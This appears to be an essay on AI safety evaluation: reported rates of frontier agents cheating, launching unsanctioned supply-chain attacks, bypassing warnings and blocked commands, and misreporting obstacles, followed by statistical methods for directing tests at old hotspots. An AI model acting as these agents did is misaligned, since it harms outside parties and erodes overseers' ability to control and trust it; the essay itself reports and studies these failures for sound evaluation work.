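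GPT-5.4 broke the rules in 14.1% of its 475 runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These differences could easily be chance, since the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The weakness therefore persisted at roughly the same level across the three releases. Anthropic's models also broke the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

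AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a lot. The kinds of cheating varied widely between models, so successive releases could cheat at a steady overall rate while breaking different rules.

### AISI's simulated attacks

In another AISI exercise, agents with live internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. AISI tested seven models over 122 runs, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions. AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, which it considers a possible cause.

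AISI then built a simulation to measure this behaviour safely, which Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. AISI used a model to write 100 scenarios in which the agent faces a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left internet access on by accident. The instructions list the networks in scope and do not mention the internet. Other models simulated every tool and website, so nothing the agents did could reach a real system. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 500 runs per model, and switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block hacking.

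The main measure was how often an agent, without being asked, attacked outside software that the target relies on (a supply-chain attack). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

The difference between Astra and Sol is too large to be chance. Even if all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results per model, the difference would be more than four standard errors. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less certain because AISI tested that model on fewer scenarios. If AISI ran it 50 times, for example, a true rate of almost 6% could still have produced no attacks, and GPT-5.5 might then be no better than Sol.

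These rates also depend on ability. Some runs used up their budget before the agent could finish an attack, so a more capable model would score higher even if it was no more willing to attack. If both models began an attack in 40% of runs, Sol would reach 6.3% by finishing about one in six, and Astra would reach 29.2% by finishing about three in four. Finished attacks matter more to a potential victim than attempts do, but their rates do not show that Astra was four times as inclined to attack.

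Users of the released product should see far fewer such attacks with the classifiers on. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what they observed.

In the ten scenarios that drew the most out-of-scope behaviour from Astra in early testing, it acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. This fell to 4 of 49 when AISI added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Without the line, Astra asked the user for permission in 82% of runs in these scenarios; GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that as permission.

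OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives results from an earlier version of AISI's evaluation, in which Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI made the simulation more realistic before its report of 28 September, and this may explain part of the rise to 29.2%. The two reports may also count attacks differently. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable because both models' rates come from the later report.

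### OpenAI's tests of the same two models

OpenAI claims in its system card that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope, and most of the card's results support this. OpenAI also ran these tests without its product safeguards. The table lists them beside AISI's.

| Tester | What the agent did | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Carried out an attack on outside software | 0% (fewer scenarios) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
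| OpenAI | Attacked a planted target that was not part of its hacking task | – | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | – | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI | Retried or bypassed a command that an automatic reviewer had blocked | – | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI | Caused an unintended outcome in a workplace task | – | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The tests in the first two rows both gave agents very hard hacking tasks, but the order of their results reversed between releases. A tester who used Sol's results to plan for Astra would have focused most on the planted targets, which Astra never attacked, and less on outside software, which it attacked in more than a quarter of runs. Out-of-scope actions remained a hotspot, but within that category the hotspot moved from planted targets to outside software.

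One explanation is that Astra obeys explicit prohibitions but tends to treat anything not mentioned as allowed. The tests with warnings and blocked commands begin just after the agent has been told to stop, whereas AISI's instructions only listed what was allowed. The effect of AISI's extra line fits this explanation, but the results with planted targets do not, because the agent left those targets alone without an explicit prohibition. OpenAI says that it penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions during training, which may have affected Astra's behavior toward the test's own infrastructure more than toward software on the internet.

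The choice of test may also have favoured one model over the other. OpenAI designed the planted-target test after July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test that copies an older model's known failure tends to make the next model look better because of regression to the mean. AISI's ten-scenario subset has the opposite bias because AISI picked scenarios in which Astra had failed, but the 29.2% comes from the wider set. The summer's incidents also led both organizations to look harder for out-of-scope actions, so the larger number of reported failures does not by itself mean agents failed more often.

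Astra's awareness of being tested could distort either set of results. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks no real person can be harmed. Souly and colleagues believe the second effect may explain some of Astra's attacks. In OpenAI's replays of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of this awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct in those replays and Sol received 73. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded the cases with signs of awareness, but that exclusion would miss any case where a model suspected a test without saying so in its written reasoning.

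*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to drawing conclusions about alignment from flags on everyday tasks. The objection is strong for the replays, because ordinary coding work rarely puts an agent in situations like those in AISI's scenarios. It is weaker for the planted-target test, which used some of the hardest tasks available.

### Which workplace failures remained

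OpenAI's workplace tests use finer categories for out-of-scope actions and other harms. Agents received ambiguous instructions for tasks in email, browser, sales and project-management software, but every task could be completed safely.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 1.7% |
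| Security weakening | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The overall rate of out-of-scope actions fell by about four fifths from Sol to Astra, but the same three areas were worst for both models, in the same order. Across the seven areas, the two models' rates correlate at 0.94, although unauthorized transactions account for much of that correlation. A tester with Sol's results would have known where to look for Astra's remaining failures.

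Results from GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, would have worked almost as well as Sol's. Terra had the same three worst areas, and its rates correlate with Astra's at 0.93. The pattern probably depends more on which tasks make it easy to overstep than on anything Astra inherited from Sol in particular.

Changing an agent's instructions can also change which failure is most common, even when the model stays the same. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a policy that tells them when to stop and ask for approval. With this policy, Sol's rate of unauthorized transactions dropped from 38.0% to 7.4%, and data exfiltration became its most common failure at 8.8%.

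### GPT-6.1 Astra and the trade-off with persistence

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorized task without checking with the user. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. The news reports give no failure rates, so the size of the change is unclear. OpenAI had also disclosed that an agent using a different model got around network restrictions during training on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

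GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. When a login fails or a file is missing, a persistent agent looks for another route. Training that rewards the agent for finishing could encourage routes that need permission as well as legitimate ones.

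This plausibly explains what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, which became more persistent and less careful about its scope in the same release. It also fits AISI's scenarios, where earlier attempts had failed and Astra sometimes justified an attack as the only route left. OpenAI attributes most misconduct in the coding replays to eagerness to finish combined with reading the user's instructions too generously.

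The trade-off explains less of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Astra is more capable, yet it was more restrained in OpenAI's tests when something blocked it. AISI's extra line cut Astra's out-of-scope actions from 52% to 8% of runs without any change to the model, so much of the problem came from how Astra interpreted unclear instructions. An agent can be persistent and still stay in scope if it asks for approval and waits for a real answer. OpenAI's approval policy cut Sol's overall failure rate in workplace tasks from 18.8% to 8.0%.

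To test this properly, researchers would train several copies of one model to different levels of persistence, then measure how often each finishes hard tasks and how often it acts out of scope. Comparing a few commercial releases can't separate the effect of persistence from that of everything else OpenAI changed between them.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of agents' work, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. If both results hold up, an agent can get better at long tasks without going out of scope more often, though problems with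 honest reporting continued after the shelved release. AISI's December test of GPT-6.2 Astra, described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), measured hacking ability, not whether the model stayed in scope.

### Areas that improved over three releases

Some of OpenAI's results improved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. One of the clearest series with published numbers is HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians out of 100 for both capability and safety. After an adjustment for answer length, scores rose from 51.8 to 60.5 to 64.7. Because the score combines medical skill and safety, it cannot show how much either improved. Scores on HealthBench Consensus, a related test, barely changed, at 95.6, 95.5 and 95.5.

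Resistance to jailbreaks is a purer safety behaviour. Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on the same jailbreak prompts, which covered biology, violence and cybersecurity. However, OpenAI had used attacker models to write those prompts to break earlier GPT models, which puts the older two at a disadvantage. OpenAI later found that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, but thezvi says this only partly made up for the decline.

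## When concentrated testing beats even testing

In the cases so far, a list of the old release's hotspots was usually still partly useful for the next release. Whether a tester should follow such a list depends on the aim of the test. Even when several entries are no longer hotspots, the list can be excellent for finding failures but poor for finding new hotspots.

### An example with 100 areas

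Suppose a system has 100 areas of equal size. Ten are hotspots where 20% of trials fail, and the other 90 fail 1% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 2.9%. The tester can run 1,000 trials and has a list of the old release's ten hotspots. Six of them are still hotspots, the other four have dropped to 1%, and four areas not on the list have become hotspots.

If the tester runs every trial in the listed areas, each area gets 100 trials. The six surviving hotspots produce 120 failures on average and the other four areas produce 4, for a total of 124. Even testing gives each of the 100 areas ten trials and finds only 29 failures, 20 of them in hotspots.

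If a hotspot counts as revealed after one failure, even testing reveals more hotspots than testing only the list. Each hotspot has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of producing no failures in ten trials, so even testing reveals 8.9 of the ten on average. Testing only the list reveals six, because it never tests the four new ones. The table adds two plans between these extremes.

| Plan | Trials per listed area | Trials per other area | Failures found | Hotspots revealed (out of 10) |
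|---|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 100 | 0 | 124 | 6.0 |
| Half on the list, half elsewhere | 50 | 5 or 6 | 71 | 8.8 |
| About double for listed areas | 19 | 9 | 39 | 9.4 |
| Even | 10 | 10 | 29 | 8.9 |

The half-and-half plan reveals almost as many hotspots as even testing and finds more than twice as many failures. The extra failures help a developer who needs training examples, but a team that wants to know which weaknesses exist learns little from a twentieth failure in the same area.

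The plan that reveals the most hotspots gives each listed area only a modest number of extra trials. Before any testing, a listed area has a 60% chance of being a hotspot, while an unlisted one has a chance of 4 in 90, or 4.4%. A hotspot has an 80% chance of passing each trial. After 12 trials, the chance that a listed area is a hotspot that hasn't yet failed is 0.6 × 0.8¹², or 4.1%, so another trial there is slightly less likely to reveal a hotspot than a first trial in an unlisted area. Giving 19 trials to each listed area and nine to each of the others comes close to the ideal split and beats even testing on both counts.

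When the budget is small, concentrating on the listed areas also finds more hotspots than even testing. With 100 trials, even testing gives each area one trial and reveals two hotspots on average, while giving each listed area ten trials would reveal 5.4. The two plans reveal the same number at about 410 trials, and even testing reveals more with larger budgets.

With even testing, about nine of the 90 ordinary areas would also fail at least once by chance, so the tester should run more trials in a newly failing area before adding it to the list.

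### How much of the list must survive

The list can lose most of its entries and still find more failures than even testing. Let r be retention and h the share of all areas that are hotspots in the new release. Hotspots fail at rate p and other areas at rate q. The average number of failures per trial is then:

list only: r × p + (1 − r) × q

even testing: h × p + (1 − h) × q

The difference is (r − h) × (p − q). Since p is larger than q, testing the listed areas finds more failures whenever retention (r) exceeds the hotspots' share of all areas (h). In the example, that share is 10%. If only two of the ten old hotspots remained, testing the listed areas would yield 48 failures, compared with 29 from even testing. If one remained, both plans would yield 29.

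The calculation assumes that every area on the list was a hotspot in the old release. If noise put false hotspots on the list, r should be the share of listed areas that are hotspots in the new release.

The same reasoning applies to averages when areas come in more than two kinds, as real ones do. Testing only the areas on a list finds more failures than even testing if those areas fail more often in the new release than areas do on average. In Sheng and Lu's data, the mathematics problems that Qwen2 had failed met this condition. A tester who ran only those problems on Qwen2.5 would have found about 3.4 times as many failures per trial as one who ran the whole set. In the jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, the gain was only about 1.7 times because the models failed on more than half of all answers. At that rate, even a list of areas that always fail would less than double the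 failures found per trial, so targeting can help more on systems that rarely fail.

A tester who cares about consequences can replace the failure rate with the expected harm per trial. Suppose one ordinary area involves payments, and each failure there does 50 times as much harm as a failure elsewhere. Its 1% failure rate then counts as 50%, more than a hotspot's 20%, so it belongs on the list even though it is not a hotspot.

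### Measuring the overall failure rate

If the tester runs only the list, 12.4% of trials will fail, more than four times the true overall rate. The stratified estimator corrects for this kind of imbalance. It measures the failure rate separately in each group of areas, then weights each group by its share of all areas:

overall rate = (N₁ / N) × rate₁ + (N₂ / N) × rate₂

Under the half-and-half plan, about 62 of the 500 trials in the listed areas fail (12.4%), and about nine of the 500 trials elsewhere fail (1.8%). The list covers 10 of the 100 areas, so the estimated failure rate across all areas is 0.1 × 12.4% + 0.9 × 1.8%, or 2.9%. This formula doesn't work for a list-only test, which gives no failure rate for the other 90 areas. To estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use, the tester would instead weight each group's failure rate by its share of users' requests.

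The precision of the estimate depends on how the tester divides the trials. Its variance is the sum, over the groups, of

(Nⱼ / N)² × Sⱼ² / nⱼ

where nⱼ is the number of trials in group j and Sⱼ is the standard deviation of a single trial's result. For areas that fail at rate p, S equals √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.40 for the hotspots and 0.10 for the other areas. In a group that contains both kinds of area, S² is the average of p(1 − p), provided the tester spreads the trials evenly within the group.

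Neyman allocation minimizes this variance by giving each group trials in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) traces the method to the statistician Jerzy Neyman's work of 1934. With a perfect list, the products are 10 × 0.40 = 4 for the hotspots and 90 × 0.0995 ≈ 9 for the rest, so about 31% of the trials go to the hotspots. The variance is then a third lower than under even testing, and the standard error of the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.41 percentage points. Achieving the same reduction with even testing would take almost 500 more trials.

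Neyman allocation concentrates trials much less than a search for failures would. In the example, a hotspot fails 20 times as often as an ordinary area but gets only four times as many trials. An area that always fails has a standard deviation of zero, so it needs hardly any trials. Log injection came close to always failing in the code-security tests. A tester looking for examples of failures would start with such an area, but one measuring the overall rate needs only a few trials there to confirm its failure rate.

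The list will rarely be perfect. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives a formula for how much a wrong allocation raises the variance. If a* is the share of trials that a group should get and a is the share it does get, the variance is its minimum multiplied by the sum of a*² / a over the groups. Suppose the tester trusts the list completely and gives the listed areas 30.9% of the trials, but the list is no better than a random draw of ten areas. Their ideal share is then 10%, and the sum is 0.1² / 0.309 + 0.9² / 0.691, or 1.20. The variance is 20% higher than under even testing, which would have been ideal in this case.

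The table shows how the list performs at four levels of retention. The last column assumes that the tester gives the list 31% of the trials each time.

| Old hotspots that remain | Failures from list only (even testing: 29) | Hotspots revealed by list only (even testing: 8.9) | Variance of the overall estimate, compared with even testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 29 | 1.0 | 20% higher |
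| 45% | 96 | 4.5 | About the same |
| 60% | 124 | 6.0 | 9% lower |
| 100% | 200 | 10.0 | 33% lower |

Retention above 10% is therefore enough for testers who want to find failures. Testers need about 45% to get a better estimate from this allocation, and about 90% to reveal hotspots from the list alone with 1,000 trials.

A tester who expects only 60% of the hotspots to remain can reduce the list's share to 21%, which lowers the variance by 13% instead of 9%. The plan with 19 trials per listed area and nine elsewhere is close to that split, so at 60% retention it beats even testing at finding failures, revealing hotspots and estimating the overall rate. If the list were no better than chance, the plan would lose little. It would find as many failures as even testing and reveal 8.8 hotspots instead of 8.9, and its variance would be 5% higher.

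If the tester doesn't know how much of the list remains, they can estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes a method for auditing model outputs that starts with ten randomly chosen items from every group, then divides the remaining budget according to the spread it finds. If all ten items in a group were successes, the estimated standard deviation would be zero, and the group might get almost no further trials. The method therefore adds half a success and half a failure to each group's count, so zero failures in ten gives an estimated failure rate of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 0.21.

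That adjustment pulls the allocation towards even testing when failures are rare. In the example, a typical pilot would find two failures among ten trials in the hotspots and none among ten elsewhere. The method would then give about 18% of the remaining trials to the hotspots, rather than the ideal 31%. This loses some of the possible gain, but the formula above shows that giving too many trials to a worthless list can also do harm.

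### Choosing individual items with active testing

A tester can also set a separate chance of selection for every test item. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for cases where labelling is expensive, and tried it on image classifiers. Favouring the items that seem most informative biases the plain average of the results, but they showed how to remove the bias while also reducing the variance.

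The correction divides each result's weight by how heavily the tester favoured that area. Under the half-and-half plan, each listed area gets five times as many trials as under even testing, so a failure there counts as one fifth of a failure. The other areas get just over half as many, so a failure there counts as 1.8 failures. With these weights, the 62 failures in listed areas and nine elsewhere add up to about 29, the number that even testing would have found.

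Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a version of this weight for tests that never repeat an item:

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

N is the number of items in the pool, M is the number the tester will test, m is the item's place in the order of selection, and q is its chance of selection at that point. Suppose the tester will test 100 items from a pool of 1,000. If the first item selected had five times the chance it would have under even testing, it gets a weight of 0.28. An item selected with the same chance as under even testing gets a weight of 1. If the tester tests the whole pool, every weight is 1 because there is no imbalance to correct.

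A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how likely each possible answer is to be correct. The method uses these estimates to set each item's chance of selection, favouring items where they predict a large error by the model under test. In earlier versions, researchers retrained the surrogate repeatedly as labels came in, which would take a lot of compute for a language model. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and then left it unchanged.

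They tested the method on four text-classification datasets, with two sizes of Llama 2 as the models under test and budgets of up to 400 labels. The median squared error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random selection, roughly the same improvement as adding 47% more randomly chosen labels. This gain is close to that of the perfect list in the example. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters also worked well for a model ten times its size.

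The most useful result for testing a new release is that the surrogate can be an older model. Llama 2 models worked as surrogates for choosing items to test Google's newer Gemma 3. These models come from different companies, so the result probably reflects items that are hard for many models, which also explained much of the value of old jailbreak lists. Berrada and colleagues also describe a variant for tests with known correct answers, in which the surrogate's error on each item sets that item's chance of selection. If the old release is the surrogate, this variant favors the items it failed but gives other items some chance of selection.

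The method performed poorly in one case, when the larger Llama 2 guided tests of a copy of itself on a dataset of film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced this to many incorrect labels, which probably distorted the estimate by making easy items look like failures. The method rarely selects easy items, so it gives a large weight to those it does select, and a few false failures among them can skew the result. A judge model that mislabels refusals as failures could distort a safety test in the same way.

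A tester who runs the method once also needs to know how far to trust the result. Berrada and colleagues estimated the error by resampling the weighted results, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

These experiments covered tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks where the model writes its answer, and lists testing successive releases as one use. It reports results close to those of an ideal Neyman allocation, which is the allocation a tester would choose if they already knew the true spread in every group.

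### What software testers learned

Software engineers have compared targeted, even and random testing for decades. In partition testing, they divide a program's inputs into groups and test each group, while in random testing they draw inputs from the whole range. In 1984, simulations by Duran and Ntafos surprised many people in the field by showing that partition testing found only slightly more faults than random testing with the same number of tests.

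Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that partition testing does well when a group of inputs contains a high concentration of failures. It can do far worse than random testing when failures lie in groups that get few tests. If all the groups are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is always at least as likely as random testing to find a failure.

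*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) recounts how later work extended this to groups of different sizes. If the number of tests in each group is proportional to its size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find one or more failures, wherever the failures are. Chen and Yu proved in 2000 that no other allocation offers this guarantee. This is a reason to test areas of different sizes in proportion to their size rather than equally.

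In the example with 100 equal areas, testing each area once has a 95.7% chance of finding at least one failure. Choosing 100 trials at random has a 94.7% chance, so the guaranteed gain from even testing is small. Running all 100 trials on the ten areas in the old list is almost certain to find a failure if six of them are still hotspots. The chance drops to 63% if none are and each fails 1% of the time, and to zero if the developer has completely fixed all ten.

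The guarantee is useful mainly to a tester who knows nothing about where a program fails. Chen and colleagues say that other allocations may be better when the tester has such information, and an old list of hotspots can provide it. But the list gives little information about the areas it leaves out, so the case for proportional testing still holds in those areas. Chen and colleagues also suggest looking for neglected groups and testing them more thoroughly. Their procedure for a limited budget starts with one test per group, then repeatedly adds a test to the group with the fewest tests relative to its size.

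To direct tests of a program's next release, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005), in *Predicting the location and number of faults in large software systems*, built a statistical model that predicts how many faults each file will contain, based on the file's current code and its past faults and changes. Software testers have an advantage over outside testers of AI systems because programmers can list the files that a release has altered, while outsiders usually cannot tell which behaviours a developer has retrained.

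In *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) studied two releases of a telephone-switching system and found that the modules with the most faults before release had among the fewest afterwards. In the first release, 93% of the faults found before release were in modules that had no faults later. In the second, 77% were. These results seem to contradict the case for using old faults as a guide.

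Two replications found the opposite. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) covers three telecommunications projects, in which the figure was between 13% and 36%. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) covers five consecutive releases of another switching product, in which it was between 2% and 26%. Across these releases, the number of faults in a module before release correlated with the number afterwards, with coefficients between 0.27 and 0.88.

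The later studies are stronger evidence of how common the pattern is, because they cover eight projects or releases and the original covers only two. Their follow-up was shorter. The original included a year of operation, while Galinac Grbac and colleagues had only the results of tests at customers' sites. But longer follow-up could only have lowered the later studies' figures, because any new fault would remove a module from the group with no faults.

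All three studies compared stages of a single release, so they do not directly measure whether faults persist from one release to the next. They are still relevant because uneven testing probably explains the original result. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, suggest that testers may have examined some modules so thoroughly that they found nearly all the faults, leaving few for users to encounter. Other modules may have seemed sound because nobody had tested them properly. Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on testing effort, so they could not check this.

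Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe another case that supports the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that 94% of the faults in one project's released software were in modules that had seemed relatively sound during testing. The pattern did not recur in the next project, which had the same developers and tools. Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to how much effort the teams had spent on reviews and tests.

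### How a list loses its value

The same two processes can make a list of AI hotspots less useful over time. Developers fix the areas on the list, and testers who look only at those areas don't learn about failures elsewhere.

If a developer fixed all six surviving hotspots in the example, 1,000 trials on the list would find ten failures and miss all four remaining hotspots. Spreading the same trials evenly would find about 18 failures. Successful fixes can therefore push a list below the break-even point. OpenAI's planted-target test may be a real case. GPT-6 Astra never attacked the planted targets, but in AISI's simulation it attacked outside software more often than its predecessor did.

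A tester still has to check that the fixes worked, though this takes few trials. An area that still failed 20% of the time would have a 4% chance of passing 14 trials in a row, so 140 trials would be enough to check ten areas. The tester should write new prompts for these trials, in case the developer trained the model on the old ones.

A list of hotspots can also become outdated without any fixes. Suppose six of the ten hotspots survive each release and four new ones appear at random among the other 90 areas, so the overall failure rate stays at 2.9%. A team that spreads 1,000 trials across the original ten areas in each release would find 200 failures in the first release, then 124, 82 and 58 in the next three. The team would probably conclude that the system was becoming much safer, when only the list was becoming less useful. Because the team tests only the listed areas, every failure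 it records would be in one of them, which would seem to confirm that it was testing the right places.

Recording the number of trials as well as failures makes this mistake easier to spot. With failure counts alone, an area that was never tested looks the same as one that had no failures in 50 trials and is probably not a hotspot. The team in the example has no evidence about 90 of its 100 areas after the first release.

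The remedy is to reserve part of the budget for trials spread evenly over the unlisted areas, regardless of the records. *TS-Neyman* (2026), which presents a method that updates the allocation after every trial, likewise recommends a minimum quota for each group. Such methods can misallocate trials early on, when they have only a few results, and a quota ensures that unlucky early results don't permanently end testing of a group.

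The size of the reserve determines how quickly the team will notice a new hotspot. In the example, 100 trials spread over the 90 unlisted areas would have a 22% chance of revealing any given new hotspot. The chance rises to 39% with 200 trials and 71% with 500. A small reserve will miss most new hotspots in a single release, but testing later releases can still reveal a hotspot that persists.

The team can also use the reserve to decide when to stop relying on the list. If the listed areas fail more often than the reserve areas, the list is still above the break-even point for finding failures. Under the half-and-half plan, the two rates would be about 12.4% and 1.8%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Once the rates are about equal, the team should build a new list from the reserve's results.

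## Choosing which agent scenarios to rerun on a small budget

A tester without a list from an old release can build one during the test by using each result to decide what to run next. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Chowdhury (2026) compared this approach with spreading trials evenly across scenarios, using an AI agent that serves airline customers. With 50 trials, their best policy scored about three and a half times as high as even testing. But the score counts every failure, including repeated failures of the same scenario, so it is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses a tester would find.

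### The airline experiment

One copy of GPT-4o acted as the agent and another played the customer. In each scenario, the customer had a goal, such as cancelling a flight, and the agent had the airline's rules and booking tools. Fifty of the 70 scenarios came from τ-bench, a public benchmark, and Maji and Chowdhury added the other 20. They judged each trial by comparing the agent's actions and the final booking records with a reference solution.

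Maji and Chowdhury recorded 824 trials, between 6 and 17 per scenario, and then replayed them. Whenever a policy chose a scenario, a program revealed one of that scenario's recorded results. They shuffled the results 30 times and gave every policy the same 30 orders.

Each failure received an impact score that depended only on the scenario. The score was 5 if the task involved an irreversible action, 4 if it changed a booking and required payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 for looking up information. The aim was to get the highest total score.

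Two of the six policies did not use earlier results. One ran the scenarios in turn, and the other chose them at random. A third policy usually ran the scenario with the highest failure rate measured so far, and a fourth usually ran the one with the highest failure rate multiplied by impact score. Both chose a random scenario one time in ten. The last two policies used Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson published in 1933.

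### How Thompson sampling chooses a scenario

Thompson sampling represents the plausible failure rates for each scenario with a Beta(a, b) distribution, where a is one plus the number of failures so far and b is one plus the number of passes. The mean of the distribution is a / (a + b).

Suppose a scenario with an impact score of 4 has failed three of its four trials. Its failure rate has the distribution Beta(4, 2), with an average of 0.67. The program draws a random failure rate from this distribution, say 0.71, and multiplies it by the impact score to get 2.84. It does the same for every other scenario and runs the one with the highest result. If the program runs this scenario and it fails again, the distribution becomes Beta(5, 2), with an average of 0.71. If it passes, the distribution becomes Beta(4, 3) and the average falls to 0.57.

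Because the draw is random, untried scenarios can still be selected. A scenario with no trials starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes every failure rate equally likely. If its impact score is 5, it has a 43% chance of scoring above 2.84. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the program less often selects scenarios that usually pass.

The contextual version also uses 17 features of each scenario that are known before any trial, such as whether it involves a payment or several flights. After each trial, a simple statistical model learns from all the results so far and predicts a failure rate for every scenario, including those the agent hasn't tried. The prediction counts as two extra trials:

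a = 1 + 2 × predicted rate + failures

b = 1 + 2 × (1 − predicted rate) + passes

If the model predicts that an untried scenario will fail 80% of the time, the scenario starts at Beta(2.6, 1.4), with an average failure rate of 0.65 instead of 0.5. After three failures in four trials, the average would be 0.70, close to the 0.67 it would be without the prediction. The features therefore matter most when a scenario has few results of its own.

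### Which part helps at which budget

The table shows each policy's total as a share of the best total available from that number of recorded trials. For 50 trials, the best total is 250, from 50 failures with an impact score of 5 each.

| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even testing | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random choice | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
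| Highest failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

The features improved Thompson sampling by about ten points of impact at both 50 and 100 trials but made no detectable difference at larger budgets. The random draws helped at 300 and 500 trials, where the contextual policy beat the simpler policy by 76 and 46 points respectively. The simpler policy, which was based on failure rate and impact, chose a random scenario one time in ten however much it had learned. The two policies did not differ detectably between 100 and 200 trials.

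Most of the gain at 50 trials required neither the features nor Thompson sampling. The contextual policy beat testing scenarios evenly by 153 points. Choosing scenarios by failure rate alone gained 104 of those points, and multiplying failure rate by impact gained another 39. A small team could do that calculation in a spreadsheet.

The policies converge at 700 trials largely because the replay contains only 824 results, so any policy that uses 700 of them will include most of the failures. In a live test, an adaptive policy could keep rerunning the scenarios that fail most, so its lead in total impact might not shrink.

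### Counting each failing scenario once

The reported costs imply that the contextual policy found about 44 failures in its 50 trials, while evenly spread testing found about 22. The average impact per failure was also higher under the contextual policy, at 4.9 compared with 2.9. Together these differences produce the 3.5-fold gap.

The 50 trials in even testing cover 50 different scenarios once each, so the 22 failures come from 22 different scenarios. Maji and Chowdhury do not report how many scenarios produced the contextual policy's 44 failures. Their average impact of 4.9 means that nearly all of them came from scenarios with the top impact score. If each failing scenario counted only once, even testing would still score 62 points, and the contextual policy would need failures in at least 13 different top-impact scenarios to beat it.

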